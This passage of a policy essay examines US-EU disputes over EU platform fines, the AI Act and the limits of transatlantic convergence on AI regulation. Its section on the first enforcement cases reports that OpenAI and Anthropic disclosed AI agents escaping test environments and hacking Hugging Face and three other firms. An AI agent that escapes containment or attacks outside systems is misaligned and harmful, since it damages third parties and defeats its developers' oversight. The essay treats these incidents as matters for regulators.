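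Defenders of the laws start from a different tradition of free speech. American courts allow the government to punish very little speech short of incitement to violence or other crimes. Germany bans Holocaust denial, and Denmark has made it illegal to burn the Quran. The DSA leaves such national laws as they are, and the Commission says the DSA's safeguards against arbitrary removal protect speech. Digital Watch reports that a 2025 conference session, *Transatlantic rift on Freedom of Expression*, closed with calls for Europe to keep its standards, enforce them properly and look for allies among other democracies. The argument against concessions is that if Europe gives up a law under threat, it will face more threats meant to win further concessions.

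*Europe must drastically adapt enforcement strategy against big tech*, an opinion piece from the IAPP, the privacy profession's association, accepts that argument but also grants that technology companies have a point when they liken their fines to tariffs. European law tries to prevent harm, while American law usually applies after harm has happened. A company used to the American approach will therefore see a fine for conduct that, in its view, harmed no one.

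Much of this dispute is about whether a rule's unequal effect is evidence of intent to discriminate. The effect alone is weak evidence, because if American companies provide most of the large platforms, any rule for large platforms will fall mostly on them, whatever lawmakers intended. The evidence would be stronger if lawmakers drew the thresholds to spare European firms, or if regulators ignored the same conduct by European firms.

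The Daily Signal's *Why Trump's Tech Defense in the EU Is an 'America First' Policy*, an opinion piece from February 2026, cites Schwab's 2021 proposal to raise the thresholds, which analysts thought would have kept European companies out of the law's scope. This suggests that Schwab meant to exclude them. But the law needed the approval of the whole Parliament and the national governments, and the version they passed later came to cover Booking.com as well. Critics disagree on what that proves, because ITIF counts Booking.com as Dutch and the Daily Signal counts it as American. Both descriptions are defensible, since the company is based in Amsterdam and has an American parent.

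The large fines of 2025 give a way to check enforcement.

| Company | Fine | Law | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple (US) | €500 million | DMA | April 2025 |
| Meta (US) | €200 million | DMA | April 2025 |
| TikTok (Chinese-owned) | €530 million | GDPR | May 2025 |
| Google (US) | €2.95 billion | Ordinary competition law | September 2025 |
| X (US) | €120 million | DSA | December 2025 |

The Commission fined Apple for stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its App Store. It fined Meta for making users choose between paying and letting it use their personal data for advertising. Both decisions concern specific conduct that the companies could change, whereas a foreign company pays a tariff regardless of its conduct. The cost of complying with the DMA is more like a tariff, because gatekeepers must bear it even if they never break a rule, and smaller European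 rivals do not. The two fines are weak evidence about whether enforcement is biased, since almost every company that could have been fined was American.

The X case is more useful, because the DSA covers a more varied group. About half of the very large platforms are American. By the end of 2025 the Commission was also investigating the Chinese platforms AliExpress, Temu and TikTok, and several pornography sites based in Europe. It fined X over its blue checkmarks, which anyone could buy, and its records of advertisements. Neither finding required X to delete anyone's opinions, so the fine does not support the charge of censorship. Breton's letter supports that charge much better, because in it a senior official used the law to pressure a platform over a political interview.

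On this evidence, the fines look more like enforcement than discrimination. A planned law on sharing financial data may be a clearer case of protectionism. According to Burwell and Propp, established European banks have campaigned to exclude DMA gatekeepers from the scheme. If so, the banks are trying to use the gatekeeper label, which is meant to restrain dominant platforms, to keep American competitors out of a different market.

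### Negotiating under threat

On 21 February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office, the White House issued a memorandum calling for tariffs and other responses to foreign rules and fines that it considered discriminatory. The memorandum's fact sheet named the DMA and the DSA. The White House also asked the US Trade Representative to consider reopening investigations of European digital taxes under Section 301, a provision of American trade law that can lead to tariffs.

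Burwell's *The art of the transatlantic deal*, published the following month, advised Europe to offer Trump concessions it could easily make. The EU could cut its tariff on cars from 10 percent to the American rate of 2.5 percent, since large American vehicles do not sell well in Europe. It could also promise to buy more American gas and weapons, which it was going to do anyway. Gas shipments from the United States had already tripled between 2021 and 2023. In return, neither side would impose new tariffs while they talked. Burwell answered the objection that Europe would be giving more than it got by arguing that most of these steps served European interests too.

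She also told the EU to show that it could hurt the United States. Officials in Washington barely understood Europe's tools for trade retaliation and did not take them seriously. But she thought retaliation would be useful only as part of a larger deal, and that Europe's best source of strength would be faster economic growth and more unity among its members.

Burwell included regulation in the bargain, but her examples were environmental and human rights rules. She suggested classing the United States early as a low-risk country under the EU's deforestation law, and opening talks on how to enforce a directive that holds companies responsible for abuses in their supply chains. Many European politicians already wanted to soften both laws. She did not propose concessions on the DSA or the DMA. She suggested a modest digital policy agreement on matters such as electronic invoices, perhaps with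 joint limits on sending personal data to countries like China.

In 2021 Burwell had warned against splitting digital policy into separate channels, but she now thought a scattered set of talks was "probably more achievable and effective" than another TTC. She expected short consultations on single problems, technical forums such as the one on financial regulation, and yearly political dialogues on energy, China and cybersecurity. She had little hope for the dialogue on technology competition while Trump was attacking Europe for fining American companies. Her new position was a concession to circumstances, and separate channels still have their old drawbacks. She asked, for instance, whether the energy dialogue could also settle a dispute over methane rules.

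The first big deal, a trade agreement reached in July 2025, partly followed her outline. The two sides' joint statement of 21 August mentioned neither the platform laws nor the digital taxes. Four days later Trump threatened more tariffs on countries with such laws and taxes. Burwell had warned in March that he would alternate threats with praise for deals, and that Europe would have to prove its value again the day after signing one. Even so, four days was a disappointingly short respite, and it suggests that leaving the hardest subject out of an agreement does not end the dispute over it.

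The administration was also pressing the EU over free speech. In a cable leaked in August, the State Department told its diplomats to lobby for a narrower definition of illegal content in the DSA. The Commission called the censorship claims "completely unfounded". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, then warned American companies that obeying the DSA in ways that restricted what Americans could see might break American law. A platform that applied one set of content rules worldwide could therefore face penalties in both the EU and the United States.

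In November Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, went to Brussels and linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the digital rules. The Commission fined X eleven days later. On 16 December the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, accused the EU of "discriminatory and harassing" lawsuits, taxes and fines, and suggested the United States would retaliate. A week after that, Secretary of State Marco Rubio barred five Europeans from entering the country over their work on content moderation. One was Breton, and the others came from organisations that track hate speech and disinformation. The Commission condemned the bans and again asserted its right to regulate.

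The Commission continued enforcement after the bans, opening its investigation of X's Grok tool the next month. The bans also did not satisfy the administration's supporters. *We can fight the EU and Big Tech at the same time*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from late February 2026, urged American leaders to use every means of pressure they had against European rules.

By May 2026 the critics were also worried about Europe's influence elsewhere. ITIF's *Washington is ceding the digital world to Brussels and Beijing* (2026) describes an EU investment package for Kenya that came with help designing the country's digital regulations, while no American official was there to offer an alternative. ITIF is far less sympathetic to the DMA than Burwell is, but its complaint is close to her 2018 warning about leaving Europe to set the world's rules.

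## The AI Act and US-EU cooperation on AI

Burwell was more hopeful about cooperation on AI than on platforms. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two months before the TTC began, but the law was still far from final, and the United States had no AI law of its own to defend.

### The Joint AI Roadmap

The TTC's ministers issued a Joint Roadmap on trustworthy AI at their December 2022 meeting in College Park. Brookings' *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*, written while the AI Act was still a draft, describes the roadmap's three commitments. The two sides would agree on common terms and build a shared collection of methods for testing AI. They would coordinate their work in international technical standards bodies. They would track new risks, including cases where AI had already done harm, and work towards compatible ways of evaluating systems.

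The terms to define included "risk", "bias", "robustness" and "safety". Shared definitions are useful. If American and European authorities measure bias differently, a company that sells hiring software on both continents may have to test it twice, and could pass one test and fail the other. Standards matter at least as much, because the AI Act states many of its requirements in general terms. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, for instance, but relies on standards bodies to work out what that means for an exam-marking or credit-scoring program.

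In their April 2023 assessment, Burwell and Rodríguez praised the roadmap but worried that it had come too late. National governments had settled their position on the AI Act the same month as the College Park meeting, and Parliament was about to settle its own. The Act would then define risk for anyone selling in Europe, whatever the TTC said. The roadmap also recommended cooperation on standards but did not require it.

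Burwell and Rodríguez still wanted the TTC to make AI its test case. The EU and the US agreed on what AI should be for and on some things it should never do, such as social scoring. But the EU was writing a binding law while the US relied on voluntary guidance, and Burwell and Rodríguez wanted to know whether shared aims were enough when the methods differed so much. If they were, the TTC could try the same approach on quantum computing and satellites. They wrote that the crucial test was whether the Act's definition of "high risk" would be compatible with the TTC's work.

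That test never gave a clear result, because the Act has its own list of high-risk uses and products and Congress passed no comparable law.

### The December 2023 commentary

The EU institutions reached a deal on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, after three days of negotiation. Within days, Burwell, Brookie and colleagues, in *Experts react*, gave their first impressions for the Atlantic Council. Burwell's contribution is a short commentary of three paragraphs. She makes four main claims:

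- Governments will now go beyond codes of conduct and voluntary guidelines. The Act bans some uses of AI that infringe human rights. Developers of high-risk systems must give details of their training, be open with users and offer a means of appeal.
- The Act has much the same aims as two documents from the Biden administration, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and an executive order on AI. But Brussels has "real rules", with serious fines behind them.
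- Overall, the United States and the EU are "headed in the same direction", although many questions about implementation remain.
- The Act separates governments that want to protect citizens from abuses of AI from those that use AI to strengthen the state. Her example is China's work on social scoring, which the Act bans.

Burwell also interviewed Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei for the Atlantic Council. They had steered the Act through the European Parliament, and she asked them what the hardest compromise had been, how the law would affect innovation and whether other countries would adopt something similar. Her questions show what she thought was important, but give little evidence of how she would have answered them.

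Several of her colleagues in the collection were more doubtful. Rose Jackson, who ran the Council's programme on democracy and technology, pointed out that nobody outside the negotiations knew exactly what the Act contained, and advised readers to be sceptical of definitive verdicts. Burwell wrote that the "final text" did not class social media recommender systems as high-risk, a prospect that had worried American companies. Her claim was premature, since no final text had been published, but it turned out to be right. Jackson also doubted that the United States could engage meaningfully until it had a federal privacy law.

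Konstantinos Komaitis, another fellow at the Council, objected to the exemptions for police and security services, which he feared could allow mass surveillance. The deal banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, but police might still use emotion recognition. They could also sort people by their biometric data in some cases, and governments had a further exemption for national security.

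His objection weakens Burwell's comparison with China, because European governments evidently wanted to use AI for the state's purposes as well as to protect people from it. But the comparison still partly holds. As Propp explained in the same collection, the deal let police use live facial recognition in public only for limited purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack or finding the suspect in a very serious crime. The national security exemption is more worrying, because it leaves much more to each government's judgment.

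Nicole Lawler, also at the Council, worried about enforcement. France, Germany and Italy had lobbied against obligations for the large models that underlie chatbots because they feared for their own start-ups. They might now protect those companies by enforcing the law weakly. Millions of small European firms were reportedly still breaking the GDPR years after it took effect. She also doubted that the EU's budget would pay for enough staff at the new AI Office.

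Brookings had already challenged the claim that the United States and the EU were headed the same way, although nobody in the collection did so directly. It found that the principles in the Blueprint overlapped almost perfectly with those in the draft AI Act and in a voluntary framework from the US standards agency. All three include accuracy, safety, non-discrimination, transparency and privacy. But Brookings found "more differences than similarities" in the specifics.

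The draft Act would regulate hiring software more extensively than American law did. Developers would have to meet every requirement for high-risk systems and register the software in a public database. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could apply existing discrimination law to the software but had no power to impose most of the Act's other requirements. The United States also had no rule equivalent to the Act's disclosure requirement for chatbots. Many federal agencies had not worked out what they could do about AI. A 2019 order from the first Trump administration told agencies to write plans for regulating it, but only five of 41 had done so by the end of 2022.

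Brookings published its analysis before Biden's executive order of October 2023, which narrowed the gap somewhat. But an order cannot give agencies powers that Congress has not granted, and the next president can cancel it. Burwell's comparison is therefore a fair description of what the two governments wanted, but it was much too early to say they would end up with similar rules.

### The October 2024 essay

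In April 2023, Burwell and Rodríguez described the convergence on AI as somewhat superficial, but Burwell grew more confident over the following year. In *Looking ahead to the next chapter of US-EU digital collaboration*, Burwell (2024) found "strong convergence" on digital policy during Biden's term and counted AI among the TTC's biggest successes. She credited the administration with moving from inaction to voluntary guidelines and then to an order that set rules for companies selling AI to the government. In her view, the administration had largely adopted Europe's risk-based approach, "at least in its assessment of the dangers and its objectives", an important qualification because it leaves out the laws themselves.

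Under the AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on how people use it, so a chatbot that ranks job applicants can be high-risk, but one that suggests recipes is not. Burwell therefore misdescribes the Act when she writes that negotiators hastily added provisions after ChatGPT appeared, especially to ensure that generative AI "was treated as high risk".

Burwell thought that future cooperation would depend on whether Europe tried to become more competitive by closing some markets to foreign companies, and on the American election in November. She expected Kamala Harris to build on Biden's order, and Donald Trump to withdraw it and resist new requirements such as labels on AI-generated content. If the United States chose light regulation, she expected the EU to enforce its own rules more strictly, especially against American companies.

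Burwell wanted the US and EU to talk first about how Europe would implement the AI Act, since this would determine how compatible their rules were in practice. She wanted a revamped TTC, or a similar forum, to continue these talks. She also hoped for joint work against disinformation, which AI had made easier to produce. Faked audio recordings had circulated during an election campaign in Slovakia, and a fake video of Harris had appeared on X.

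Talks about implementation were a sensible place to start because most of the standards and guidance did not exist yet, so American officials could still influence them without asking Europe to reopen the law. But the plan depended on the US government wanting to make its rules compatible with Europe's. Burwell did not expect Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law and looked to the states instead. She noted that Colorado had passed a law in May 2024 that put duties on developers similar to those in the AI Act.

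### Testing the convergence claim

Trump revoked Biden's order soon after returning to office in January 2025, as Burwell had expected. His administration's National Security Strategy of December 2025 criticised Europe's "failed focus on regulatory suffocation", as the German Marshall Fund notes in *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*. In September 2026 the administration announced an accord under which AI companies largely supervise themselves, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026).

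This is hard to reconcile with Burwell's 2023 claim that governments were moving beyond voluntary guidelines, because Washington has returned to them. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. Burwell had thought something close to this was already coming.

The two sides were not always close under Biden either. In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, Calcara (2026) describes the Biden administration's tiered rule on AI chip exports, which gave some EU members almost free access but imposed stricter licensing on others, including Poland, Greece and the Baltic states. European leaders feared that this would split their single market. Trump later rescinded the rule. Calcara's evidence is about security and trade rather than protecting citizens from AI, so it does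 not directly contradict Burwell. But one might have expected a government that saw Europe as its partner on AI to consult it before issuing the rule.

Few countries outside the EU have adopted similar laws. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, found that Peru had passed laws resembling the AI Act and that Canada and Brazil were drafting them, though both bills were stalled or watered down. Norway is adopting the Act itself. South Korea's law borrows some of the Act's vocabulary, but it requires no outside audit before a product goes on sale, and its maximum fine is about €21,000. Britain, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland chose lighter approaches.

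Bologa gives several reasons. The Act is complicated, it makes companies pay for compliance before they have sold anything, and the EU wrote it before international talks on AI had got very far. Brookings suggests another reason. Companies follow European rules worldwide only when that is cheaper than making separate versions, and they already adapt many AI hiring and lending systems to each country and language. This weakens Burwell's 2018 argument that companies will apply European rules worldwide. The argument probably still holds for physical products such as medical devices, which companies have long built to European standards.

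Europe has also moved somewhat towards the American position. In October 2024 Burwell saw "few indications of any back-tracking" on the EU's digital laws, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed its digital omnibus. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) explains that the Commission wanted to start the high-risk rules only once standards and other support were ready, with a delay of at most 16 months. Parliament preferred fixed dates so that companies could plan, and passed its position by 569 votes to 45, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. The final law used Parliament's dates.

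Supporters of the omnibus say that regulation holds back European companies. The FII Institute, a Saudi non-profit, adds that the Act misjudged the risks, because it treated most chatbots as fairly harmless and they are now at the centre of disputes over copyright, jobs and users' mental health. The German Marshall Fund is sceptical that the Act explains Europe's lag in AI, since many of its provisions had not taken effect. It also blames fragmented capital markets, energy costs and a shortage of computing power. Civil society groups accuse the Commission of abandoning the laws it used to champion.

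The omnibus narrowed the gap with Washington only slightly. The EU delayed its high-risk rules but kept them, and it banned one more practice. If the two sides are still moving in the same direction, they are moving towards lighter regulation, and the EU is doing so far more slowly.

The American states give Burwell's claim its best support. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How Wide is the Atlantic* (2026) describes three laws that resemble Europe's approach:

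- California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to be open about their safety practices.
- New York's RAISE Act adds a duty to report safety incidents.
- Illinois's SB 315 is the first law in the country to demand independent safety audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster says will start in 2028.

These laws resemble the AI Act's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models, and many of the same companies will have to obey both. They have much less in common with its rules on hiring, exams and credit. Trump has also issued an executive order that aims to override state AI laws and cut funding to states that resist. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but lawsuits and lost funding could discourage other states from passing AI laws.

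Burwell was right that many American lawmakers shared Europe's concerns, and she was right to look beyond Congress in her 2024 essay. She was wrong about the federal government, although she had warned that the election could change its course. A more cautious claim would have been that the Biden administration and Europe had similar aims, but that almost nothing in American law would preserve them.

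### The first enforcement cases

In August 2026, the Commission gained powers over general-purpose models. Besides imposing fines, it can demand information, evaluate a model, order the provider to reduce a risk and restrict the model's sale in Europe.

The Commission may use these powers first on two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both disclosed that AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the Commission's inquiries. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the victims were Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and three other firms. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' answers to its questions,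 and formal investigations could open that month.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, and some argue that an exemption for research covers this kind of testing. The exemption is meant to let developers experiment before they release a product, and these agents did escape during tests. But it would be odd if a law meant to prevent large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of human control, did not apply when both happened at once. If the Commission loses this argument, it will have little power over what developers do before release, when some of the most dangerous behaviour may first appear.

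The case partly fits Burwell's 2024 prediction that Europe would enforce its rules more strictly against American companies if Washington deregulated. But she expected Europe to be responding to American policy, and there is little sign of that here. The AI Act had set the August 2026 date before Trump's re-election, and the companies' own disclosures prompted the questions. A European developer whose agents had hacked four companies would presumably face the same questions.

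Lawler's worry about weak enforcement looks less pressing for the largest models, since the Commission is at least willing to question their developers. It remains serious for high-risk systems, because national authorities will supervise most of them and the rules for them do not apply until December 2027.

### What cooperation is still possible

Burwell's latest published remarks on AI appear to be in the January 2026 report on digital sovereignty, where AI is a fairly minor subject. In it, Burwell and Propp suggest that the G7, a group of seven rich democracies in which the EU also takes part, could be a starting point for compatible digital rules. In October 2023, G7 leaders endorsed principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima process.

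Rules can be compatible without being identical. Europe could keep its binding law and the United States its voluntary accord, while both accepted the same safety tests or the same incident report form, so that a developer would do the work only once. The G7 also includes Japan, Canada and Britain, which prefer lighter rules than Europe's and might help find a middle ground.

The code of conduct's obvious weakness is that it is voluntary, and in 2023 Burwell thought governments were moving away from voluntary codes. Its voluntary status may help now, because the Trump administration seems more likely to accept such a code than anything resembling the AI Act. But a shared form for reporting incidents is not much use if American companies can choose not to fill it in.

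Others at the Atlantic Council disagree about how much cooperation is possible. Calcara thinks a grand agreement on AI "appears unfeasible now" and recommends regular policy talks, joint planning for security risks and cooperation on easier subjects, such as older types of computer chips. An Atlantic Council (2026) brief on AI and health data calls the US and EU approaches "fundamentally different" and says it is unclear whether there is a way forward in the short term. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), which draws on two roundtables, is more optimistic and says that "much still unites" the two sides at the policy level.

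The German Marshall Fund proposes bypassing the White House through regular talks between European lawmakers and US state legislators. In December 2025 it took one Republican and two Democratic state legislators to Paris and Brussels, where they found the most common ground on protecting children and on uses of AI that no government should allow. The proposed talks would cover those two subjects. State legislators can't make agreements for the United States, but they are the ones passing its AI laws, so this may be the most practical way to pursue the talks on implementation that Burwell asked for in 2024.
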